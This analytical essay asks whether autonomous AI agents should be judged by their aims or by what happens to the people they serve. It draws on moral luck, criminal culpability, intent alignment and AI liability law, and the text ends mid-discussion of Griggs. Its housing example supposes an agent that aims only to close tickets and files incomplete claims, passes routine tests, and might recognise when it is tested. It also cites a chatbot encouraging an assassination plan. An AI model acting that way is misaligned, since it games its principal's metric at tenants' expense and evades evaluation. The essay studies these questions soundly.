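# Judging autonomous AI agents by what they tried to do or by what they did for people

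## What it means to judge an agent by its aims or by its results

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. It might read documents, fill in forms and send messages. When an agent acts for someone, somebody has to judge afterwards whether it did well. That judgement can rest on what the agent was trying to do, on what happened to the people who depended on it, or on how its steps compare with an outside standard, such as the checklist a competent caseworker would follow. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long argued over the same choice in judging human conduct.

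In ordinary work the three approaches mostly agree, because an agent that tries to help and goes about it properly usually does help. Showing where they disagree requires a slightly artificial example.

### Four housing claims

A city housing office pays part of the rent for low-income tenants. It hires a contractor that uses an AI agent to prepare the claims. A tenant sends in a lease and some payslips. The agent opens a ticket (an entry in the contractor's work queue), prepares the claim, files it with the housing office and closes the ticket. A clerk at the office then pays or refuses the claim. Assume that the tenant qualifies for the money in every case.

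| | The tenant gets the money | The tenant gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent aims at payment and files carefully** | *The sound claim.* The papers are in order and the clerk pays. | *The lost file.* The papers are in order, but the office loses them and the claim fails. |
| **The agent aims only to close its ticket and files carelessly** | *The lenient clerk.* The payslips are missing and the clerk pays anyway. | *The refused claim.* The payslips are missing and the clerk refuses. |

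Someone who judges by aims will pass both claims in the top row and fail both in the bottom row, while someone who judges by results will pass one column and fail the other. They disagree about the lost file and the lenient clerk, and in both cases the housing office determined the outcome. Whether such accidents should affect the verdict is the problem philosophers call moral luck.

The table simplifies by pairing good aims with careful filing and bad aims with careless filing, but nothing guarantees those pairings. An agent that aims at payment can misread the form, and an agent that aims only to close tickets might file perfectly if the contractor reopens every ticket with a missing document. So the agent's steps need to be judged separately from its aims.

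### What the words mean

From here on, *intention* means the outcome an agent acts to bring about. That outcome is payment to the tenant in the sound claim and the lost file, and a closed ticket in the lenient clerk and the refused claim. The ticket closes in all four cases, so the contractor can't tell from a closed ticket alone which kind of agent it has. This is *functional* intention, a pattern in what the agent does and chooses, and it doesn't imply that a program is conscious or wants anything. The pattern is easiest to see when something goes wrong. If the payslips are missing, for example, an agent that aims at payment asks the tenant for them.

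The everyday word "intention" is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three kinds: intention for the future, the intention *with which* someone acts, and intentional action. An agent that plans to file a form on Monday has an intention for the future. If it then files the form on purpose, the filing is an intentional action. Even the agent that met the lenient clerk filed intentionally, and the dispute is about the intention *with which* it filed.

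*Motive* is the reason behind the intention. Two human caseworkers who are both trying to get a tenant paid, one out of concern and the other for a bonus, have the same intention but different motives. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is whatever in its instructions or training led it to pursue that outcome, such as a contractor's prompt that sets a target for tickets closed per hour.

*Foresight* is different from intention. Suppose the agent in the refused claim wrote in its working, in effect, "the office will probably reject this without payslips", and then filed. It foresaw the refusal but did not file in order to get one. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham called a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was part of what moved the person to act, and obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it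 but would have acted without that prospect. In this report, intention means only the direct kind. The law sometimes uses the word more broadly. English judges allow a jury in a murder case to find intention if the defendant realised that death was virtually certain.

Bentham also noticed that a result you wanted can happen without your having brought it about intentionally, as when you mean to knock a man down and somebody else does it first. Likewise, if a human caseworker files the tenant's claim an hour before the agent would have, the tenant gets the money the agent was trying to secure, but the agent gets no credit for it.

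The remaining three terms describe what can be seen from outside. *Conduct* is the series of steps the agent took: which documents it opened, what it attached, and whether it checked the form before sending it. The *output* is what it produced, here the filed claim. The *outcome* is what happened to people as a result, such as whether the rent got paid and the tenant kept the flat. Outputs and outcomes are easy to confuse, but the claim in the lost file could match the sound claim word for word and still lead to a different outcome.

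### Who answers, and to whom

People often use *accountability* as a vague term of praise. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union officials, but the definition applies well here too. The contractor is an actor, the housing office is one forum for it, and a court or an ombudsman could be another. The forum doesn't have to be the actor's boss. A contractor that posts all its agent's records on a website is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody has the right to question the records or act on them.

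The definition leaves open what the account should cover. Bovens mentions the performance of tasks, procedures and outcomes as things an actor might report. A contractor could therefore account fully each month for the number of tickets its agent closed without ever reporting whether a tenant got any money.

An agent's *principal* is the person or firm whose instructions it acts on, and its *beneficiary* is the person whose interests it is supposed to serve. Here the principal is the contractor, who pays for the agent and writes its instructions, and the beneficiary is the tenant, who needs the claim to succeed. If the contractor earns a fee for each closed ticket, an agent that aims only to close tickets may be doing exactly what its principal asked. Whether it tried to do its job then depends on whose idea of the job one uses.

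Accountability also serves to assign blame, to repair loss, and to predict what an actor will do next and correct it. Repairing loss need not involve blaming anyone, and Bovens points out that ombudsmen often secure redress without any formal power to punish. In *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos surveyed the literature with software agents in mind and put most weight on prediction and correction, since a record of what went wrong lets somebody change the agent's plans or instructions.

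The four claims show how far these jobs can separate:

- After the lost file, the tenant has a loss and the housing office should make it good. The agent's side has little to be blamed for, and the thing to correct is the way the office stores documents.
- After the lenient clerk, nobody has lost anything, because the tenant qualified. But the agent needs correcting before it meets a stricter clerk.
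- The refused claim calls for all three: blame on the agent's side, money for the tenant, and a change to the agent.

A contractor that looked only at payments would not change the agent that met the lenient clerk, but might well change the one whose file the office lost.

### The agent does not answer for itself

Blame and repair must fall on someone who can bear them, and at present that is never the agent. The clearest recent ruling came in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and won a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges reasoned that the assistant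 is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

According to a report carried by Stockopedia, one of the judges had asked during the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, observed that the question became irrelevant once the court treated the assistant as a tool. The ruling concerns only one statute and the word "access", and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which covers most claims for compensation). Eric Goldman, in comments appended to McCarthy's post, adds that a software provider that gives its users enough help might itself become the legally relevant actor, and that nobody knows how much help is enough.

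Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws denying AI systems legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The essay criticises these laws for having no expiry date or mechanism for scientific review, but accepts the concern behind them, that companies will try to shift liability onto their software. Under a more detailed bill pending in Ohio, an AI system could not own property or bear liability, and liability would fall on users, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

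"The user" clearly describes a shopper with a browser, who is both principal and beneficiary. The term is harder to apply in the housing example, where the tenant may have typed their details into the agent's chat window, but the contractor configured the agent, runs it and profits from it. A rule that made the tenant answer for a botched claim would hold the wrong party responsible.

California avoided the problem of picking one party in advance. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It does not create automatic liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was more at fault.

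### Why the agent's aims still matter

If a human or a firm always answers for what an agent does, the agent's own aims may seem like a distraction. Ayres and Balkin (2024) give a good reason for caution about relying on those aims in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Much of the law makes liability depend on intention, and current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a rule that requires intention might let the people who use such agents escape liability.

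Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, agree that the agent should not be a legal person, but still want courts to look at its apparent aims. They separate *status* (whether the agent is a person with rights and duties) from *attribution* (whose conduct this is, and whether it was purposeful). They point out that courts routinely attribute intent to companies, which have no minds either. They also make a practical argument. If the law treats an agent's behaviour as meaningless, every human involved can avoid responsibility by pointing to the machine's autonomy. If courts treat the behaviour as purposeful, it becomes evidence about the choices of the people who built and deployed the agent. This is a proposal, not settled law, and the Ninth Circuit made no such inquiry.

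The housing example suggests that they are right, at least about the evidence. Suppose investigators establish that the agent that refused the claim was working only to close its ticket. They can then ask where that aim came from. If the same model chases missing payslips when another firm gives it different instructions, the fault probably lies in this contractor's instructions. If it drops claims early under every firm's instructions, the developer's training is more likely at fault. These findings help determine who owes the tenant money, what has to change, and whether the refusal was foreseeable. A contractor whose own tests had shown the agent closing tickets without payslips would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the refusal.

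More ambitiously, Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, explore what it would take for software agents themselves to be accountable to one another and to people. An agent can already do part of what Bovens's definition requires, since it can report its steps and respond to questions about them. It is harder to make an agent face consequences. An operator can retrain it or switch it off, but that doesn't compensate the tenant, and Gervais and Nay doubt that a system can be punished or deterred in any meaningful sense. For now, the contractor faces the consequences, even though the agent can supply much of the account.

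### What each view would have to collect

Someone who judges an agent by its aims will want its *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces while working out what to do. These traces have to be kept, and Cranefield and colleagues require an accountable agent to store enough information about its past reasoning to answer later questions. A trace may not match what drove the model's choices, so it makes sense to test the agent's behaviour too.

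Gervais and Nay ran such a test. They told an agent to build a working web service with user authentication, then sabotaged the attempt with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. This is decent evidence that the agent kept the goal it was given. It is weaker evidence about the housing agent, whose two possible aims would lead to the same behavior on a normal day. A useful test of that agent would give it a claim with no payslips and a ticket it can close anyway, then check whether it writes to the tenant or files the claim and moves on.

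Judging conduct requires step logs and a standard to compare them with. A log would show that no payslips were submitted with the claim, and the filing checklist would show that they should have been, whatever the agent's aim. But logs can record the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that users authorise a whole task, software prompts them to approve single operations, and harm builds up in the outcome. A log might show that a user approved forty-seven steps without showing what those steps were leading to.

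Anyone who judges the agent by its results has to find the tenants and ask whether the money arrived, how much they received, and whether it came in time to stop an eviction. Some tenants would have received the money without the agent, so their answers mean little unless they can be compared with those of similar tenants who claimed on their own. The agent's records contain none of this information because they end when the ticket closes.

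## The case for judging by what the agent tried to do

People usually react to what others seemed to be trying to do, and they seldom gather data on outcomes before judging them. Philosophers who defend judging by aims think this reaction is broadly right. In their classic text, a lecture on free will called *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) considered whether blame would still make sense if prior causes fixed everything we do. He approached the problem by examining what people react to when they blame somebody.

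### Blame as a response to ill will

Strawson points out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much if they did it by accident while trying to help you as if they did it out of contempt, but the contempt will make you resentful in a way that the accident won't. Similarly, if a stranger's scheme happens to make you better off, you don't owe the stranger the gratitude you would owe someone who meant to help. Strawson concludes that resentment and gratitude are reactions to other people's goodwill, ill will or indifference towards us.

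This explains why two acts with the same result can deserve different responses. The injury matters mainly as a first sign that somebody has failed to show the regard we expect. We learn from an excuse such as "he didn't realise" or "he was pushed" that the sign was misleading. We can still hold the person responsible in general, but they weren't treating us badly on this occasion.

Suppose human caseworkers had handled the lost file and the refused claim instead of the AI agent. Both tenants still end up with nothing. The first caseworker did everything the tenant could reasonably ask, while the second wanted to be rid of the ticket and did not care whether the tenant got paid. The second caseworker bore the tenant no malice, but Strawson counts indifference as a failure of regard too. He also thinks bystanders can feel indignation on behalf of someone they see treated with disregard, so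 an official at the housing office could judge the two caseworkers as the tenants do.

### How criminal law treats the same death

Criminal law turns this way of judging into rules. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for US states' criminal statutes, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Except for minor violations and offences for which a legislature has plainly chosen absolute liability, the Code allows a conviction only if the person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, these four terms run from most to least culpable and replace vaguer words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly".

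Take a caretaker who blocks the air vent in a flat with a gas heater. Fumes build up and the tenant dies.

- He killed *purposely* if the tenant's death was his conscious object.
- He killed *knowingly* if he only wanted to stop a draught but was aware that the tenant was practically certain to die.
- He killed *recklessly* if he was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
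- He killed *negligently* if the risk never occurred to him, but failing to notice it was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

The tenant dies in all four versions. Only the first caretaker intended the death in the narrow sense, and the Code likewise defines "intentionally" as "purposely". The second and third foresaw the death or the risk of it. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, negligence is not enough for a conviction.

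A mistake counts in the caretaker's favour to the extent that it changes what he intended or knew. If he thought the heater was electric, he didn't mean to kill anyone or know that he would, though prosecutors could still argue that he should have checked.

The four terms do not rank aims alone, however. The negligent caretaker had no bad aim, and a court can fault him only by comparing him with a reasonable person. Even recklessness needs such a comparison, as the chapter *Criminal Attempts* observes. Someone who judges by aims can reply that the reckless caretaker showed how little the tenant's life mattered to him. That reply is harder to make for a negligent caretaker who cared a great deal about the tenant and knew nothing about gas.

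### Attempts that harm nobody

Suppose the caretaker blocks the vent in order to kill the tenant, but the tenant is on holiday and comes home to find it blocked, so nobody is harmed. Someone who judged only by results would have no complaint, while someone who judged by aims would treat this caretaker much like the one whose plan worked. *Criminal Attempts* describes attempts as the most striking conflict between the claim that liability should depend wholly on the defendant's state of mind and the claim that it should depend partly on what happens.

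The law largely judges attempted crimes by their aim. In England, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 makes it an offence to do something "more than merely preparatory" with intent to commit a crime. In the United States, the Model Penal Code grades most attempts at the same level as the completed crime, according to the treatise section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*. Hawaii adopted the same rule in *Grading of criminal attempt* (Hawaii Revised Statutes, 1972), which puts an attempt in the same class and grade as the offence attempted. According to the commentary published with it, the sentence could differ only for murder.

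The stated reason for this grading is the danger a person may pose in future. The drafters wanted to reach people who had, in words the treatise quotes, "manifested a propensity to engage in dangerous criminal activity". Two of the Code's other choices fit that purpose. It removes a defence for some people whose crimes could not have succeeded. For example, someone who buys goods wrongly believing they are stolen is as willing to deal in stolen goods as a buyer who got the facts right. The Code also keeps a defence for people who abandon the attempt, since they no longer show the same propensity.

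Deterrence is a weaker reason for punishing failed attempts than the danger the person still poses. Anyone who tries to kill has already accepted the risk of the penalty for killing, so an extra penalty for failing may not add much deterrence. But the caretaker whose tenant was on holiday could try again next week. Whether he deserves less punishment because nobody died is a question about moral luck, and it doesn't affect how dangerous he is.

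Even the law of attempt doesn't punish a bare wish. It requires an act beyond preparation, which suggests a sensible rule for reading an AI agent's reasoning trace. An agent that considers filing without payslips and then writes to the tenant for them has not attempted anything wrong. An agent that tries to file a forged payslip has attempted something wrong, even if the upload fails because the file is too large and the outcome data will show no harm.

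### Trying to help and managing to help

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have drawn a similar line between aims and results. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name *intent alignment*. His example of a failure was an AI that wants a world full of paperclips while people want human flourishing.

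The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano imagines a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, and would still be aligned. If the assistant thinks H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges, that counts as aligned behaviour because buying apples was the assistant's best guess about how to do what H wants.

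He keeps the definition narrow because a broader one would include many problems that he considers much less urgent and that would probably need quite different techniques. More knowledge would make the apple-buying assistant better at its job without changing what it is trying to do, but it would only make the paperclip maker better at making paperclips. A developer who confused these two kinds of failure might try to fix a bad aim by making the system more capable.

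In the housing example, H is the contractor, who may only want tickets closed. So anyone who uses Christiano's definition to judge an agent on the tenants' behalf has to change H to the tenant.

*Impact alignment* is the corresponding term for what a system actually does. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an agent impact aligned if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. He defines intent alignment by what the agent would do if it pursued its apparent objective without making mistakes. Good intent implies good impact, he adds, if the agent also has *capability robustness*, which means that it still pursues its objective well in conditions it did not meet in training.

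An agent can avoid every bad action simply because it hasn't yet had the chance or the ability to do damage, so its good behavior doesn't prove that it has a good aim. One reader of Hubinger's post gave the example of a robot whose only objective is to win at chess. A weak robot plays sensible moves and harms nobody, but a much stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug its opponent's tea.

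### Aims and situations nobody has tested

The chess robot illustrates a second argument for judging by aims, one that doesn't depend on what anybody deserves. Whoever decides whether to keep an agent running needs to know what it will do next, and a record of good results may be a poor guide to that.

Suppose testers run an agent 1,000 times and see no harm. Let *p* be the chance of harm on each run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest harm rate that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence:

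$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 1,000 clean runs, it gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of harm. A popular agent might carry out a million runs a day, so that limit would allow up to about 3,000 harms a day. The true rate could be zero, but testers would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one harm a day.

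The ceiling of 3,000 incomplete claims per million applies only if the runs in service resemble the runs in testing. Suppose all 1,000 test claims came with payslips, while 2% of real claims arrive without them. An agent that aims only to close its tickets could pass every test. It would then file 20,000 incomplete claims per million, far above the ceiling.

Knowing the agent's aim would help here. Someone who knew that it was working only to close tickets could predict, before any incomplete claim arrived, that it wouldn't ask for the missing payslips. Ordinary claims can't reveal the aim, so even a thousand of them won't change the odds the testers gave each aim beforehand.

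Claims with missing payslips are much more informative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent trying to get claims paid writes to the tenant 95% of the time, and an agent trying to close tickets does so 10% of the time. Each letter then multiplies the odds of the better aim by 9.5, and letters in three independent trials multiply them by more than 850. Three well-chosen tests can therefore provide more evidence of the agent's aim than a thousand routine successes, at least if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

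The argument depends on aims being fairly stable. If a small change in the contractor's prompt gives the agent a different aim, knowing its aim in one setting won't help much in another. Gervais and Nay's agent kept its goal under sabotage, which is encouraging, but that result comes from only one coding task. We also can't infer an agent's competence from its aim. Even if a contractor knows that its agent is sincerely trying to get tenants paid, it still has to find out whether the agent can read a payslip.

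### When sincere effort ruins people

The main objection to judging agents by their aims is that they can fail to achieve them. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds*, cites the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft as an example. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to false sensor readings, and 346 people died. It's debatable whether software that simple was trying to do anything, but it certainly wasn't designed to crash planes.

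Even a skilled agent with good intentions can still cause harm. Another reader of Hubinger's post imagined an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and couldn't see what capability the researcher was supposed to lack. If a tenant loses a flat because a well-meaning agent misread a deadline, the loss is the same as if the agent hadn't cared.

Defenders of the view can reply that carelessness is often evidence about aims. An agent that is trying to get the tenant paid has a reason to check the form, because checking makes payment more likely. Christiano's definition includes something like this, since an aligned AI decides whether to ask H a question by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. A caseworker who forgets the payslips once may have made an honest mistake, but if the caseworker forgets them again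 after ninety-nine refusals, it is hard to believe that he or she is trying to get anybody paid.

I think a human caseworker would have no good answer to that.

An AI agent may have one, though, because many agents start each task with no memory of the last. The housing agent may never learn that the office refused the earlier claims, and its hundredth omission is then no better evidence of its aims than its first. The contractor could see the refusals piling up, so if it did nothing, the contractor was careless, not the agent. Likewise, the aircraft software could learn nothing from the first crash, so any judgement about aims after the second has to be about people.

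The reply is also empty if its defenders take every bad result as proof of a bad aim, because they are then judging by results. They need separate evidence about the aim, such as how the agent responds to correction. An assistant who was trying to please H, for example, will buy oranges next time if told that H prefers them.

Some cases will stay unclear even then. If an agent badly misunderstands what people want, one observer may say that it is trying to help and failing, and another that it is pursuing something else. Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody quite knows how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He warns against assuming that a system's motive matches its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to maximise it.

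### If the agent has no will

Talk of contempt and goodwill may seem out of place when the actor is a program. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) explains that an AI agent can't have a guilty mind under current law, because the law doesn't regard it as having a mind. He discusses the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

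Strawson thinks it makes no sense to resent some actors. Unlike excuses such as "he didn't realise", pleas such as "he's only a child" change how we see the person and not just the injury. We then tend to take what he calls the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. His examples are all human, but a program without any experiences would be an even clearer candidate for this attitude.

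If AI agents have no will, the argument about desert doesn't apply to them, and nobody owes the housing agent gratitude or resentment, whatever pattern its choices show. The argument still applies to the people around the agent. A tenant can reasonably resent a contractor that set a target for closed tickets and never asked whether anybody got paid.

The argument from prediction doesn't depend on the agent having a will. The chess robot's tea is dangerous even if the robot feels nothing about its opponent. Strawson writes that when we take the objective attitude toward someone, we concentrate on understanding "how he works" so that we can decide what to do about him. An agent's functional intention is part of how it works, so understanding that intention helps us decide what to do about the agent.

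Philosophers disagree about how far apart the two arguments are. Strawson thought that people who defend blame only as a way to regulate behaviour leave out something vital, but McGeer (2014) reads his position as a consequentialist one, which would bring the case from desert closer to the case from prediction. A contractor can act without settling that dispute or the one about machine minds. If it finds that its agent abandons tenants whenever payslips are missing, it can change the agent's instructions or stop giving the agent those claims.

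## The case for judging by what happened to people

In both the lost file and the refused claim, the tenant doesn't have the money when the rent falls due. The first tenant might be glad to hear that the agent was trying to get the claim paid, but still owes the rent. People who judge by results think we should judge the agent by whether the tenants got paid, since the service exists to get them paid.

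The case for judging by results is probably stronger for a program than for a human. A caseworker's sincere effort may have some worth of its own, and a tenant may owe thanks for it even when it fails. If an AI agent has no will, its effort has no such worth. Its aim still helps predict how it will treat the next tenant, but anyone who values the aim for that reason already cares about results.

### Right acts and good motives

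The philosophical version of this view is *actual-outcome consequentialism*, which holds that an act is right if nothing else the person could have done would have turned out better. The person's intentions and expectations don't affect whether the act was right. G. E. Moore defended a version of this theory in *Ethics* (1912).

Some of utilitarianism's verdicts sound harsh, but the theory allows people to judge an act and the person who did it differently. J. J. C. Smart, who defended utilitarianism, imagined a man who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, pulls out a drowning stranger and finds that he has saved Hitler. The rescue was wrong by utilitarian standards, but Smart still approved of the rescuer's motive, since people who want to save drowning strangers usually do good.

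In the housing example, the agent that met the lenient clerk did nothing wrong by this test, because careful filing would have got the tenant the same money. Careful filing is still the better policy, because the agent must act before it knows what the clerk will decide, and a claim with payslips is more likely to succeed. A consequentialist can therefore tell the agent to file carefully and still wait to see who got paid before judging what it did. That judgement depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which can be hard to establish.

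The theory is less helpful for deciding who owes the tenant money after a claim fails. Its only test is which payment would do the most good, and that might have nothing to do with who caused the loss.

### Why those who gain should also pay

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) that to act is to bet on how things will turn out, and that we owe something when we lose the bet, even if it was a sensible one. He restated and extended the argument in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998).

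Honoré starts from the fact that nobody fully controls what they do. A competent driver who sets out from Oxford to Glasgow will probably arrive safely, but that depends partly on the road, other drivers and luck. People take credit for the good results anyway. If the market moves in a business manager's favour, the manager gets credit for the firm's success, although not moral credit. He thinks that people who accept this credit can't disown their results when luck goes against them. Under this principle, which he calls "taking the rough with the smooth", whoever controls a situation and stands to gain from it must also bear the risk of loss.

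This *outcome responsibility* is much weaker than blame. If you unavoidably trip someone, you have done nothing wrong, but you should still apologise and help them up, and you might have to take them for treatment. Honoré thinks the fall was your doing and that you therefore have some duty to put it right, but he doesn't think you deserve punishment.

Honoré's other reason is that people understand who they are partly through what they have done, including what they did by mistake. While in detention, the Czech dissident Václav Havel wrote a letter asking for his release, and the authorities later used it to discredit him. He spent years blaming the circumstances before he accepted the mistake as his own. Honoré thinks that people who disown all the results they didn't intend come to see themselves as objects that things happen to.

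An obvious objection is that some people, through no fault of their own, lose far more bets than they win. Honoré replies that even they gain protection when others must answer for the harm they do, and that most of them want to be treated as responsible for their actions. In *Outcome Responsibility*, Zellentin (2018) finds the original account unsatisfactory. She examines an example from the philosopher David Miller, in which an unusually clumsy person knocks over a vase in a cut-glass shop. The stray movement of an elbow hardly looks like an action. Miller answers that clumsy people should know they are clumsy and stay out of such shops, so the action that matters is entering the shop.

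That answer works well for AI agents. The argument from identity doesn't apply to a program with no sense of self, and the contractor, not the agent, collects the fee when a claim succeeds. The contractor also chose to send the agent into the housing office, as the clumsy shopper chose to enter the shop. If the contractor takes the fee when a claim succeeds by luck, Honoré's principle gives it a reason to compensate a tenant whose claim fails through an error that nobody could have prevented.

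The principle covers only situations that the contractor controls, so it wouldn't make the contractor pay for the lost file.

### Liability without fault

*Strict liability* turns this idea into law. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) contrasts it with negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Under negligence, people are liable for harm from their faulty actions, whereas under strict liability they are liable for harm from their actions, faulty or not. Both require a link between the defendant and the harm, so nobody is liable merely for being nearby.

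*Product liability* applies strict liability to things that people make and sell. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless in making it. The usual justification is that manufacturers should carry the risks of modern production because they can spread the cost of a few injuries across the price of thousands of units, while an injured customer would have to bear the whole loss.

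The strictest law on this subject that clearly covers AI is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The explanatory recitals in the text sent for signature, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), state that liability without fault is the "sole means" of adequately sharing the risks of modern technology. They also list AI systems among the products covered, including those that customers use online.

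Suppose an AI agent takes over the caretaker's job of running the heating and ventilation in a block of flats. It closes a vent to save fuel, and fumes from a gas heater make a tenant ill. A claim under the directive would go roughly like this:

1. **The tenant finds someone to sue.** The main candidate is the manufacturer, which includes the developer of an AI system. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the tenant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A firm that substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer too.
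2. **The tenant proves a defect, damage and a link between them.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What the agent was trying to do is beside the point, and so is how hard the developer worked on it.
3. **The court can make the proof easier.** Once the tenant shows that the claim is plausible, the developer must hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the tenant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.
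4. **The developer raises its defences.** It escapes liability if it proves, for example, that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. It can normally also escape by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. But that defence fails if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within the developer's control.

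A developer that still controls an agent's updates therefore has a poor excuse if it argues that the agent learned the behavior after it was sold. The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

The defence for undiscoverable defects brings a small element of fault back into strict liability. But it doesn't depend on what the particular developer knew, so its engineers' ignorance of a defect isn't enough. Member states may remove the defence for some categories of product.

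The directive does not compensate everyone whom a product hurts. If the heating agent was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, the tenant who fell ill gets nothing under it. It also wouldn't help the tenants in the housing claims, because neither pure economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. A tenant who became ill after an eviction might try to claim, but would have to show that an agent that forgets payslips is unsafe, which seems hard to argue. National laws on contracts and carelessness might still help.

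The directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to cover those marketed before that date, so a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". An agent already on the market by that date stays under the old directive.

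### What California took away and what it left

California's AB 316 is much narrower than strict liability. It removes the defence that the AI system acted autonomously, but *Civil Code section 1714.46* keeps "any other affirmative defense". The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences would survive, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). AB 316 also leaves in place the general rule, set out in the same analysis, that people answer for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill".

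Suppose a tenant sues the contractor after the refused claim. The contractor can't answer that the agent decided by itself to leave out the payslips. It still has four other arguments:

- It took ordinary care, for example by testing the agent on incomplete claims before using it.
- Nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the agent would file without payslips.
- The omission didn't cause the loss, because the office would have refused the claim anyway.
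- Someone else was at fault, such as the developer, the housing office or the tenant.

The first two are about fault and could defeat a negligence claim by a tenant who lost everything. The last might only reduce what the contractor owes.

The argument about foresight will probably cause the most trouble. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a good lawyer can recast the first defence as the second. A court could separate them by asking what the contractor already knew from its tests and logs. But if an agent did something bizarre for the first time, the tenant might have no remedy in negligence, which someone who judges by results would see as a gap in the law.

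### Two tests for discrimination

US employment law judges employers by both their intentions and the outcomes of their practices. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans *disparate treatment*, which means treating people worse because of their race, sex, religion or another protected characteristic. It also bans *disparate impact*, which means using an apparently neutral requirement that excludes one group much more than another and that the employer can't justify.

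The Supreme Court recognised the second test in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in other departments. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it began requiring new employees in those other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The appeals court found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the company was helping to pay for employees' schooling.

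The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the workers anyway. It said Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The company had never shown that the diploma or the tests measured ability to do the jobs, and employees who had met neither requirement were still doing them satisfactorily.

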